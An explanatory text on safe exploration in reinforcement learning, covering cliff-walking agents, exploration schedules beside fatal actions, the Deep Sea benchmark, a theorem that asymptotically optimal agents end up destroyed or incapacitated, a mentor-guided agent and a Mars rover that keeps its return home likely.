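*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives an even smaller example, with three states, in which the best choice depends on how much the agent explores. In one state the agent chooses between actions l and r. If it never explores, r is worth 75.8 and l 74.9. If it explores half the time, r is worth 58.6 and l 58.8, because r leads to a state where a random action can lose a lot of reward.

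On the cliff grid, keeping one row between the path and the cliff is enough to make falls rare. From the row above the edge squares, a fall normally takes two consecutive random steps down, and the chance of this is about 0.6% per crossing. The route is only 15 steps long. SARSA may still settle on the top row if its step size is large. *Numerical Computing with Python* uses α = 0.5 in its code for the task, so a single fall moves an estimate halfway to the value of falling. The agent then avoids that square, so the estimate can stay too low for a long time.

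### The risk of one attempt

A random action has probability 0.1, and one of the four directions leads over the edge, so the chance of a fall is 2.5% on each square beside the cliff. The edge path has 11 such squares: the start, where a random step right is a fall, and the ten squares directly above the cliff. The chance of crossing all 11 safely is 0.975¹¹, or 76%, so about 24% of attempts end in a fall. The figure is approximate because a random step left or up can change how many times the agent risks a fall.

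At that rate, the agent falls about once for every three episodes it completes. Its average reward is close to −50 per episode, compared with −13 for the same path without random actions.

The textbook's figure plots reward per episode over 500 episodes. After poor early results, Q-learning collects roughly −50 per episode and SARSA roughly −25. Q-learning has found the better path but collects less reward than SARSA while exploration continues. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a similar experiment with Q-learning at ε = 0, 0.1 and 0.2, in which more exploration led to worse performance.

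The same effect appears in Flappy Bird, where a bird flies through gaps between pipes and a collision ends the game. *FlapAI Bird* (2020) reports that Q-learning flew very close to the pipes. Its best score was 1896 without random actions and 1125 with ε = 0.1. SARSA kept nearer the middle of the gap, and its best scores at the two settings differed by only 448.

SARSA is still unsafe despite its caution. The start is next to the cliff, so even the longest detour begins with a 2.5% risk of falling. If the first fall destroyed the agent, an agent on the edge path would have a 94% chance of destruction within ten attempts, and an agent on any other route would have at least a 92% chance within a hundred. SARSA also learns about the cliff only from falls, so some falls happen before it can learn to keep away.

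### Fading exploration out

The obvious remedy is to explore less as learning proceeds. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* mentions two common versions, lowering ε gradually to zero during training and switching off random actions after training. On the cliff grid, if ε shrinks gradually, both algorithms end up on the edge path and the falls eventually stop. This works because each fall loses the learner only 100 points and sends it back to the start.

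With a permanent hazard, the agent also has to survive the exploration. Its chance of surviving forever is the product of (1 − p_t) over all steps, where p_t is the risk on step t. As in the earlier examples of shrinking risks, this product is above zero only if the p_t add up to a finite number.

Because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the chance of survival is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the remaining risks eventually add up to less than one half. The chance of dying from then on is at most that remaining sum, so an agent that gets that far has at least an even chance of surviving forever.

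Suppose a fall is fatal and the agent keeps returning to one square on the edge. If ε is 1/t on the t-th visit, the chance of a fatal step is 1/(4t). The agent has a 45% chance of surviving ten visits, 15% of surviving a thousand and 2.6% of surviving a million. In the long run it is certain to fall. If ε is 1/t² instead, its chance of surviving forever is 2/π, or 64%.

Under the faster schedule, even if the agent keeps visiting the square forever, it randomly chooses each action there only 0.41 times on average, mostly on the first visit. That may be too few times to learn anything about an action that never looks best.

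As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, SARSA updates its estimate for an action in a given state only when the agent tries that action there, so the usual convergence theorems require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Singh and colleagues add a second requirement, that the policy eventually become greedy, meaning that the probability of choosing anything but the highest-valued action tends to zero. They call a policy that meets both requirements "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. Under a GLIE policy and some technical conditions, SARSA's estimates converge to the correct values and its policy converges to an optimal one.

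Singh and colleagues prove that the agent tries an action in a state infinitely often if its probabilities of choosing that action, summed over all visits to the state, add up to infinity. Their example of a suitable schedule is ε = c/n, where n is the number of visits to the state so far and c is between 0 and 1. This ε shrinks slowly enough for the sum to be infinite. They also give a schedule for Boltzmann exploration, designed to keep the probability of even the lowest-valued action at or above c/n.

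The proof requires an infinite sum for every action, including a fatal one, but the agent can survive only if the fatal action's sum is finite, so no schedule can satisfy both conditions. The same conflict underlies a more general theorem on agents that keep trying every action. Singh and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the MDP is ergodic, which rules out permanent hazards.

The conflict also arises in finite time. Suppose one action in a state is fatal and exploration chooses uniformly among all actions. If the schedule is long enough to give each action an average of one random trial there, the agent's chance of survival is at most e⁻¹, or about 37%. To keep the total risk from that state below 1%, the designer must limit the average to about a hundredth of a trial per action. Avoiding this limit requires treating the fatal action differently from the others, but a learner that starts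 with no information cannot identify it.

Some convergence results do not hold if exploration decays to zero. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2026) gives one for SARSA when a formula with adjustable weights replaces the table of estimates, as in most large problems. The result requires every action to keep a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions. The risk beside a permanent hazard therefore never falls below a fixed minimum, and the probability of surviving repeated visits shrinks at least geometrically.

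Singh and colleagues also prove that SARSA with a table of estimates and a fixed ε converges to the best policy among those that explore at that rate. They point out that the proof requires the step size to shrink to zero, so in the long run the agent keeps taking exploratory actions but can no longer learn from them. Beside a cliff, it would keep risking a fall even after it could no longer learn from one.

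### States that random actions hardly ever reach

The cliff is one wrong step from the edge path, so random actions find it quickly. They are far less likely to find a state that requires a long sequence of correct choices. Suppose the agent has two actions at each step, only one of them is correct, and any error sends it back to the beginning of the sequence. Let T(k) be the average number of random steps needed to make k correct choices in a row. To get to k + 1, the agent first needs k in a row and then one more choice, and half the time that choice is wrong and everything starts again:

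T(k + 1) = T(k) + 1 + ½·T(k + 1).

This gives T(k + 1) = 2·T(k) + 2, and since T(0) = 0, T(k) = 2^(k+1) − 2.

| Correct choices in a row | Average number of random steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 62 |
| 10 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 |
| 50 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The number roughly doubles with each additional choice. An ordinary random walker with a wall behind it, starting 20 squares from a hazard, enters the hazard after only 420 steps on average, because each step away from the hazard sets it back by one square. Distance therefore protects an agent much more when a wrong choice undoes all its progress toward the hazard.

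*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) turns such a sequence into a test problem called Deep Sea. The agent steers a boat that starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid. At each step the boat moves down one row and either left or right by one column, and the episode ends after N steps. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure, worth 1, or a bomb, worth -1. To open it, the agent must choose "right" at every step. The action that means "right" varies from square to square, so the agent cannot open the chest by repeating one action.

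A uniformly random policy opens the chest with probability 2^(−N) per episode. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) puts the average wait at about a million episodes for N = 20 and 10¹⁵ for N = 50.

Epsilon-greedy exploration can be even slower. Each move right along the diagonal carries a small penalty, so until the agent has opened the chest, it prefers "left" wherever it has learned which action moves which way. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it goes right in those places only 5% of the time, and the chance of doing so 20 times in a row is about 10⁻²⁶. Without random actions, the agent would be unlikely ever to open the chest.

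This protection disappears if the agent's rewards lead it towards the hazard. In the gas turbine of Hans and colleagues, eight increases in fuel from the starting point made damage unavoidable. An agent that chose uniformly among raising, lowering and holding the fuel would begin with eight increases only once in 6,561 attempts on average. A learner whose reward rose after every increase might make all eight without a single random action.

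### Better explorers find the bomb sooner

Osband and colleagues use Deep Sea to argue for "deep exploration", in which the agent considers how an action will position it to learn something later. One way to do this is with an optimistic agent, which assumes that the chest contains treasure until it has opened it, and goes right wherever it has learned which button does that. In each episode it learns the directions in at least one more square on the diagonal, so it opens the chest within N episodes.

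In the method that Osband and colleagues develop, the agent draws one set of value estimates before each episode, from those that fit its experience so far, and follows it for the whole episode. In about half of these sets, the chest contains treasure, so the agent needs at most about 2N episodes on average. Epsilon-greedy exploration makes a random choice at every step, so its deviations rarely take the agent far.

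In Osband and colleagues' version, a bomb subtracts one point and the agent avoids it in later episodes. Suppose the bomb instead destroyed the boat permanently. On a 50-by-50 grid, the optimistic agent would open the chest within 50 episodes and have a 50% chance of being destroyed, since a bomb is as likely as treasure. A uniformly random agent's chance of being destroyed over the same 50 episodes would be about 2 in 100 trillion. The random agent is safer only because it almost never reaches the chest, so it would be just as unlikely to find treasure.

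Experiments with neural networks confirm that directed exploration can reach much further than undirected exploration. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a standard algorithm without directed exploration could not solve Deep Sea beyond a depth of about 14 within 100,000 episodes. An algorithm that sought out uncertain states reached the goal at a depth of 250 in 99 of 100 runs of a million episodes each.

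Repeating a randomly chosen action for several steps is a simpler change that can also help. It carries the agent further when the same action keeps moving it in the same direction. When *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) varied what each action did from state to state, the advantage over ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration disappeared.

To benefit from treasure, the agent has to learn to return to it. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), one algorithm reached the goal of a 14-row Deep Sea in 12 of 15 runs of about 12,000 episodes, but had no success in the final part of training. If the goal had been a permanent hazard, the first visit would have ended each of those 12 runs. An agent can therefore run into a permanent hazard even if it explores too poorly to learn the task.

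Researchers often ignore this difference when they measure exploration. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) removes the task rewards and measures how much of the state space an agent visits, so a dangerous state counts as much as a useful one. This is reasonable in a simulator, where the agent can start again.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) gives an example from Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with many rooms and deadly obstacles. An agent that acts at random needs several hundred thousand steps on average to pick up the first room's key, and several million to leave the room. The paper's agent received a bonus for unfamiliar screens, and one run visited all 24 rooms. Once such agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept playing with dangerous objects, for example jumping back and forth over a moving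 skull. The paper suggests that these moments may have stayed unfamiliar because they are hard to reach and so were rarer in the agent's experience than safer ones.

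## Why an agent that keeps trying everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated

No exploration schedule lets a SARSA learner try every action infinitely often and also survive beside a fatal one. One might hope that a cleverer agent could escape this conflict by reasoning about what an action would do instead of testing it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that cleverness does not help if the agent must also perform well, in the long run, in every environment it might face. (Michael Cohen, the first author, is not the Cohen who worked on safe zones.)

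The paper's setting is much broader than an MDP. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The response may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent might never be in the same state twice, and the environment never resets. The environment need only be computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of each response to any desired precision. In one of the paper's examples, the agent earns 1 for correctly calling the current step number "prime" or "composite", and 0 otherwise.

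### Performing well from here on

The value of a policy at a given moment is its expected future reward, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled so that 1 means maximal reward forever. The optimal value is the highest value any policy could achieve from that moment. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the optimal value shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero.

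Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 two thirds of the time and another gives a reward of 1 one third of the time. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pressing the better button must tend to 1. A weakly optimal agent only has to press it on a share of steps that tends to 1, so it can keep experimenting in bursts, pressing the other button many times in each, as long as the bursts become rare enough.

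*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduced both definitions and proved that no deterministic agent can meet the strong one. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) then presented Inq, a randomised agent that does meet it, provided the agent does not grow more and more farsighted over time. Randomness helps because it lets an agent explore less and less often without ever stopping, as under a GLIE policy, for example by exploring with probability 1/t on step t.

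That simple schedule is not enough in some computable environments, because something important may happen only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores at those steps with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, and the agent has a 29% chance of never exploring at any of those steps. Inq instead explores more when it expects to learn more.

Asymptotic optimality is a weak standard in one respect, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position. An agent in a trap can therefore count as optimal, as in Plaut and colleagues' Hell. Researchers already knew that agents designed for the stricter standard of low regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues showed that agents meeting even the weaker standard end up destroyed or incapacitated.

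### Why the agent must always try once more

Suppose an office robot keeps passing the top of a staircase for as long as it runs. If it drives straight ahead there, it falls, and one fall in ten destroys it. Its destruction is then "accessible infinitely often". In general, an event is accessible infinitely often if some situation recurs forever and following a fixed plan for k steps from that situation would cause the event with probability at least ε, where k and ε > 0 are constants. A program must be able to recognise the situation and compute the plan.

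The proof also needs the paper's No Heaven assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1. Maximal rewards may still occur infinitely often, but they cannot fill nearly all of the future that counts toward the agent's value. Without this assumption, an agent could stop exploring once it was set to receive near-maximal reward forever, because it would have almost nothing to gain.

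Under these conditions, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. More exactly, if a recognisable situation recurs forever, then with probability 1 the agent carries out every computable plan of any fixed length from that situation infinitely many times. Cohen and colleagues call this the Try Everything lemma and prove it by contradiction.

Suppose the robot drives ahead at the stairs four times, survives, and never does it again, although it keeps passing them. A second world could behave exactly like the true one until the fifth attempt, then give the maximum reward forever. This world is computable because a program can simulate the true one, count the attempts, and change the rewards after the fifth.

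The robot never makes the fifth attempt, so its experience would be the same in both worlds, and so would its behaviour. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays below 1 in the true world, so it stays below 1 in the second world too. But in the second world, a value of 1 is available every time the robot passes the stairs, so the robot's value never converges to the optimal value, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The same argument works for any number of attempts, so the robot can never stop for good.

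A plan with several steps needs an extra argument, because the robot might often begin it and never finish. Suppose the robot carries out the first m − 1 steps infinitely often but completes all m steps only four times. It is then infinitely often one step away from a fifth completion. In a world where a fifth completion leads to maximal reward forever, the robot passes up a value of 1 each time it doesn't take that step. This is the same contradiction as before, so the result for plans of m − 1 steps implies the result for plans of m steps.

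Asymptotic optimality requires success in *every* computable environment, no matter how unlikely it is. The second world therefore counts even if the robot has excellent evidence that stairs do not lead to bliss, and even if a sensible observer might give the idea a probability of one in a trillion.

### From trying everything to destruction

Each time the robot carries out the dangerous plan, its probability of being destroyed is at least ε, whatever happened before. Its chance of surviving n attempts is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero. If ε is one in ten, this bound drops below 1% after 44 attempts. If ε is one in a million, it takes about 4.6 million attempts, but the lemma guarantees that those will happen too. On the cliff edge, the agent had a chance of surviving forever if its exploration faded fast enough to keep the total risk finite, but the lemma rules out every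 such schedule.

The theorem holds for any event, not only destruction. If the true environment satisfies the No Heaven assumption, then with probability 1 the event either happens or stops being accessible infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined, and the proof works for whichever definition the reader prefers. Destruction could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, but either definition might misclassify an agent that had arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine.

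The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it covers only dangerous situations that make up a lasting share of the agent's time, such as one step in every ten. It would not cover a staircase that the robot passes only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, since an agent can make mistakes on such a small share of steps and still be weakly optimal.

### What the theorem leaves open

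The theorem gives no time scale. Suppose the robot drives ahead at the stairs with probability 1/t on its t-th pass, and one fall in ten is fatal. It then has a 47% chance of surviving a thousand passes and a 24% chance of surviving a million, and the chance drops below 1% only after about 5 × 10¹⁹ passes. If its owners retire it after ten years, it might well never be destroyed. The practical danger depends on how often the agent tries things, and the theorem sets no minimum for that over any finite period.

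"Incapacitated" is also a technical term here, meaning that the agent is still intact but its destruction has become inaccessible. A robot that moves to another floor is not incapacitated if it can get back to the stairs within some fixed number of steps, because the dangerous plan can include the trip back. A robot that has lost its wheels may qualify. A robot that becomes sturdier over the years may also qualify if its chance of a fatal accident shrinks towards zero under every plan, though few people would call it incapacitated.

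Cohen and colleagues defend the word "incapacitated" by appealing to real-world cases. They accept that a chess program is not incapacitated just because it cannot destroy itself. But they argue that a person or an autopilot that had lost every means of self-destruction would have lost many other abilities too, and they note that mental hospitals treat even a pen as a means of self-harm. This argument is persuasive for an agent that acts freely in the world, though it is not part of the proof.

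A common objection is that people learn well without testing everything. They make plans without checking whether the laws of physics will change tomorrow. The theorem does not apply to an agent that excludes such possibilities from the start. Its proof depends on a second world where falling down the stairs leads to endless reward. If the robot's designers rule out every such world, the robot can avoid the stairs and keep its guarantee.

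The designers have to exclude the right worlds, which is difficult because they can be almost sure that something is useless or dangerous without knowing it. Many real questions are less absurd than whether physics will change. An agent that never runs a risky experiment may permanently miss a much better policy. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on a great deal.

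Much everyday exploration is safe because people can predict well enough to avoid serious harm. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish doesn't know whether they will like it but is confident that it isn't poisonous. An agent can explore similarly if it can identify actions whose rewards are uncertain but whose effects are almost certainly reversible. But to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, it would eventually have to try actions it expects to be harmful too, such as eating poison.

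### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. The best-known theoretical example, AIXI, considers all computable environments and always chooses the action with the highest expected value. It is not asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring if it expects more value from other actions.

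Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to action 1 giving 0 forever and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i, so the probability that action 1 gives 1 from step 0 is 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent always takes action 0, its value is 0.5. If it tries action 1 at step 0, there is a 1/4 chance that this pays, in which case the agent keeps taking it and has a value of 1. Otherwise it loses the first reward and goes back to action 0, which leaves 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

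0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later ones had a total prior probability of 1/204, compared with 1/2 for "never", so the probability that action 1 will ever pay is now 1/103. Even if the agent could be sure of getting full value whenever action 1 pays eventually, the expected value of another try would be at most

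(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries action 1 again. By the same calculation, another try stops being worthwhile once the probability that action 1 will ever pay is below 1/11, which is already the case after a failed try at step 9.

If action 1 would have started yielding reward at step 200, the agent that avoids it misses half the available reward for the rest of its existence, which is the drawback of not being asymptotically optimal. But if action 1 had some chance of destroying the agent, avoiding it could save the agent. Cohen and colleagues call AIXI's behaviour reasonable given their theorem.

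How much a Bayes-optimal agent explores depends on its prior. If the robot were Bayes-optimal and had a high prior probability of finding treasure at the bottom of the stairs, it would drive straight down them. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that whether AIXI avoids traps or is steered into them depends on its prior. Bayesian reasoning allows an agent to stop exploring but does not ensure that it stops soon enough, or that it has learned enough when it does.

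### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert or a trusted existing program. Mentee is Bayesian and chooses the action with the highest expected value, except when it hands control to the mentor. The mentor only has to avoid taking dangerous actions itself. It doesn't have to perform well, or even recognise every dangerous action that someone else might take.

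Mentee decides when to hand over to the mentor by estimating how much it would learn. It assigns probabilities to the environments it might be in and the policies the mentor might follow. The information gain from an experience is how much these probabilities change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Mentee estimates this gain in advance by averaging over the experiences it considers possible, weighted by their probability.

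Suppose a button gives a reward with an unknown probability, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The expected information gain from the first press is about 0.28 bits. After 98 presses, half of which produced a reward, the expected gain from another press is only 0.007 bits, because one more result hardly changes the estimate.

Exploring properly can take many steps in a row, so Mentee considers periods of every length m under the mentor's control. It also considers periods that would have started k steps ago, for each k from 0 to m − 1, so that it has some chance of completing a long one. Its probability of handing over on a given step is

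β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m)·V(m, k)},

where the sum covers all m and k. V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps with the mentor, and η is a constant that sets how readily it hands over. One-step periods contribute at most 1/2 to the probability, two-step periods at most 1/6 and three-step periods at most 1/12. These limits add up to 1 over all lengths, so β is never more than 1.

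Two guarantees hold if the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among those Mentee considers possible and Mentee does not grow ever more farsighted. The first is that β tends to zero with probability 1. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, but it would gain an infinite amount if β kept returning to some fixed level above zero.

The second guarantee is that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict the results of both following the mentor and acting on its own, so it would switch if its own policy were worse. Since this guarantee compares Mentee only with its mentor, Mentee need not try anything that the mentor avoids, and the Try Everything lemma does not apply.

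Stronger results are possible in simpler environments. The discussion of the forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* describes an agent for finite MDPs that comes close to optimal performance with help from an advisor, provided the advisor never enters traps and has some chance of taking the best action. For general computable environments, Cohen and colleagues had found no comparable guarantee that did not also imply the agent would be destroyed or incapacitated.

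### The trap grid

The test environment for Mentee was a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 on every later step. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. An agent that blindly entered ten new cells would have an 11% chance of avoiding every trap.

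Mentee's mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. The three other agents explored on their own, and all are asymptotically optimal in theory:

- Thompson sampling draws one possible environment from its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were real for a while, and then draws another.
- BayesExp explores in bursts whenever the information it expects to gain is above a threshold that falls over time.
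- Inq explores with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. Mentee's rule is an adaptation of Inq's.

Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than all three other agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. It also outperformed its mentor, because it could learn where the dispensers were and return to them, whereas the mentor wandered past them. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). The mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser, and Mentee was slow to return because its planning was approximate and looked only six moves ahead.

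The test favoured Mentee in two ways. The mentor had perfect knowledge of the traps, which a human supervisor of a real machine would rarely have. All the agents also began by treating each cell as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, so the expected reward from entering an unknown cell was about −7 (a one in four chance of −30 and a one in four chance of at most 1). An agent that maximises expected reward would therefore avoid unknown cells. The experiment shows that leaving exploration to a mentor can prevent accidents, but it hardly tests what happens when an agent's own plans lead it somewhere new.

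Mentee's main weakness is that the mentor protects it only while the mentor is choosing the actions. If the mentor always avoids a certain corridor, Mentee never learns what is there, and its beliefs may wrongly suggest that the corridor leads to a large reward. Mentee can then enter the corridor because that action has the highest expected value, which the algorithm doesn't count as exploration. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could destroy itself this way and claim only that its exploration is safe.

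The second guarantee would not reveal the mistake either, because the mentor would do just as badly in a trap. Ebtekar and Cohen address this weakness by making the agent consider very large losses possible. This lowers its expected value in unfamiliar situations, so it hands control to a mentor before acting on its own plan.

Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor to a parent. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. This lets the child learn enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate before adulthood, when nobody will be there to correct a wrong judgement.

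## A Mars rover that must be able to return

A parent can keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, but nobody can do this for a rover on Mars. The rover can limit itself to places it can probably return from, a property called returnability. Moldovan and Abbeel note that people explore this way without being told. Someone learning to fly a remote-controlled helicopter starts by lifting it just off the ground and putting it down again, staying low enough that it would still land safely if switched off.

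### The chance of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety concerns an agent that leaves a home state s₀ and follows an exploring policy π_o. At some random step T its operators recall it, perhaps because fuel is low, and it switches to a return policy π_r. The agent does not know exactly how its environment works, so it has a belief β, which assigns a probability to each MDP it might be in. The exploring policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

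E_β E_{π_o}[ Pr(π_r reaches s₀ from S_T) ] ≥ δ,

where S_T is the agent's state at the moment of recall. The probability in brackets is the chance of getting home from that state. The formula averages it over the states where the recall might find the agent, and then over the MDPs the agent considers possible.

The δ in this formula is a probability of success, so a higher value is stricter. Many papers, including one discussed below, use the same letter for the probability of failure.

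Moldovan and Abbeel's simplest test is a grid in which each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. In one example, the only way back from a move leads over a square that the agent has not seen. All five heights are equally likely and one of them would block the return, so the move is safe at level .8. An agent with δ = 1 does not make the move, even though that side has much more unseen terrain.

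### Three definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel give a small MDP in which listing safe states and forbidding the agent to leave them cannot work. One policy is safe at level .8, and another ends in a trap with certainty, yet both begin with the same action and pass through the same state. They differ in which actions they take in that state and how often.

Suppose a rover has to cross a patch of soft sand to reach a plain, and each crossing has a 10% chance of burying its wheels for good. A rover that crosses once, explores the plain and crosses back when recalled gets home with probability 0.9², or 81%. If it crosses 20 times, the probability falls to 12%. The sand is the same in both cases, so whether it is safe depends on the policy. Risk accumulates over repeated crossings, which is also why the random walker was certain to fall, and a list of states cannot represent this accumulation.

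Moldovan and Abbeel's formula requires a single return policy that does well on average across the whole belief. Requiring only that some way home exists in each MDP the agent considers possible would be too weak. Suppose a hollow has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the rover doesn't know which is which. A way home exists in either case, but the rover has to guess which exit to take, and half the time it guesses wrong.

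The third definition replaces the uncertain MDP with an average one. In the example of the unseen square, the climb works every time in four cases out of five and never works in the fifth. In the average MDP, each attempt works with probability .8, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home. In reality, it has a 20% chance of being stuck forever, because repeating an impossible climb does not help. The same confusion arose in the example of the robots with faulty brakes, where one robot in a hundred failed at every stop.

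### A bound that a computer can calculate

Even with the right definition of safety, finding a safe policy can be very hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Their proof turns a logic problem called 3SAT into a journey. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each containing three conditions on true-or-false variables. The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets at least one condition in every clause.

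In the matching MDP, the way home has one stage per clause, and at each stage the agent picks one of three states. It can move on from a state only if the corresponding condition is true, and it treats all settings of the variables as equally likely. It therefore has some chance of getting home only if a single setting opens a route through every stage, and such a setting is a solution to the 3SAT problem. A fast method for finding δ-safe policies would also solve every 3SAT problem quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

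Moldovan and Abbeel's way around this is to calculate a lower bound on the chance of getting home. They use the average MDP after all, but subtract a penalty whenever the agent takes an action whose effects are uncertain:

σ(s, a) = Σ E_β[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ].

The sum covers all next states s′. P is the true transition probability, which the agent does not know, and p is the average of P under the agent's belief. The penalty measures how far the true probabilities are likely to fall short of their averages, and it is zero when the agent knows an action's transition probabilities exactly.

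For the unseen square, the average MDP gives the climb an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of leaving the agent where it is. In four cases out of five, the true chance of staying put is 0, which is 0.2 below the average and adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the expected shortfall. In the fifth case, the true chance of success is 0, which is 0.8 below the average and adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The penalty is therefore −0.32 per attempt. In the average MDP, the agent needs an expected 1.25 attempts to succeed, so the bound is 1 − 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.6.

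The true figure is 0.8, and the naive average gave 1. The bound therefore gives twice the true probability of failure, as Moldovan and Abbeel also found for this example. This error makes the agent refuse some trips that are safe enough, but never makes it accept one that is too risky.

The return policy does not depend on how the agent explores, so the algorithm can first find the return policy with the highest bound from each state. It then looks for the exploration policy that collects the largest bonus for unfamiliar terrain, subject to the average bound at recall, minus the penalties on the way out, being at least δ. This second problem is a constrained MDP, which linear programming can solve.

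After every move the agent updates its belief, treats its current state as the new home, and plans again, so the level δ applies to each plan rather than to the whole mission. If a hundred consecutive plans each carried the full 2% risk allowed, and the risks were independent, the agent would have only a 13% chance of still being able to return to its original starting point.

### Why the cautious rover explored more

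Moldovan and Abbeel simulated the Mars Science Laboratory rover on a real height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. Instructions from Earth took 16.6 minutes to reach the rover, which could drive about 20 metres in that time at top speed. It could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only 5 degrees without slipping, so it could enter many places that it could not leave. It started with heights estimated from orbit and measured the terrain around it more accurately as it drove.

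Each simulation lasted 15,000 steps. The reduction in entropy measures how much less uncertain the rover's height map became.

| Safety level δ | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| .98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| .90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| .70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon drove into a crater and could not get out, with thousands of steps left. Its exploration bonus drew it towards unfamiliar ground regardless of whether it could continue from there. The constraint at .98 ruled out many routes, but the constrained rover kept moving and learned more than twice as much.

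Among the three constrained rovers, those with looser constraints explored more. A looser constraint helps until the rover gets stuck, and Moldovan and Abbeel tried no level between .70 and zero, so the best level could be anywhere in that range. The rover at .70 may also have been lucky, since its plans were allowed a 30% chance of stranding it. A level of 1 was impossible on this terrain.

The four figures come from a single patch of Mars, but the effect also appeared in hundreds of randomly generated grids, where safety constraints increased the share of squares the agent uncovered. Proofs of efficient exploration in ergodic MDPs do not apply to terrain with traps, so an unconstrained explorer can be inefficient there as well as unsafe.

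The details of the constraint also matter. When Moldovan and Abbeel imposed a level of .98 on the average MDP without penalizing uncertainty, the rover did as badly as it did with no constraint.

### Inferring safety from nearby measurements

The first method requires a large calculation at every step, taking about six seconds on average at level .98 for a map of 5,000 squares. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) made the problem easier by assuming that every action has one certain outcome, which the agent knows. The agent does not know how safe each state is. Because outcomes are certain, a move that is safe once is safe every time, so a list of safe states works after all.

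In the SafeMDP algorithm, each state has a safety score, and the agent must keep to states whose score is at or above a threshold h. The agent can measure the score only where it is, and the measurements are noisy. To estimate the score elsewhere, it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats nearby states as likely to have similar scores. For each state, the model gives a best estimate and a standard deviation, which is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. The agent uses these to calculate an interval that should contain the true score.

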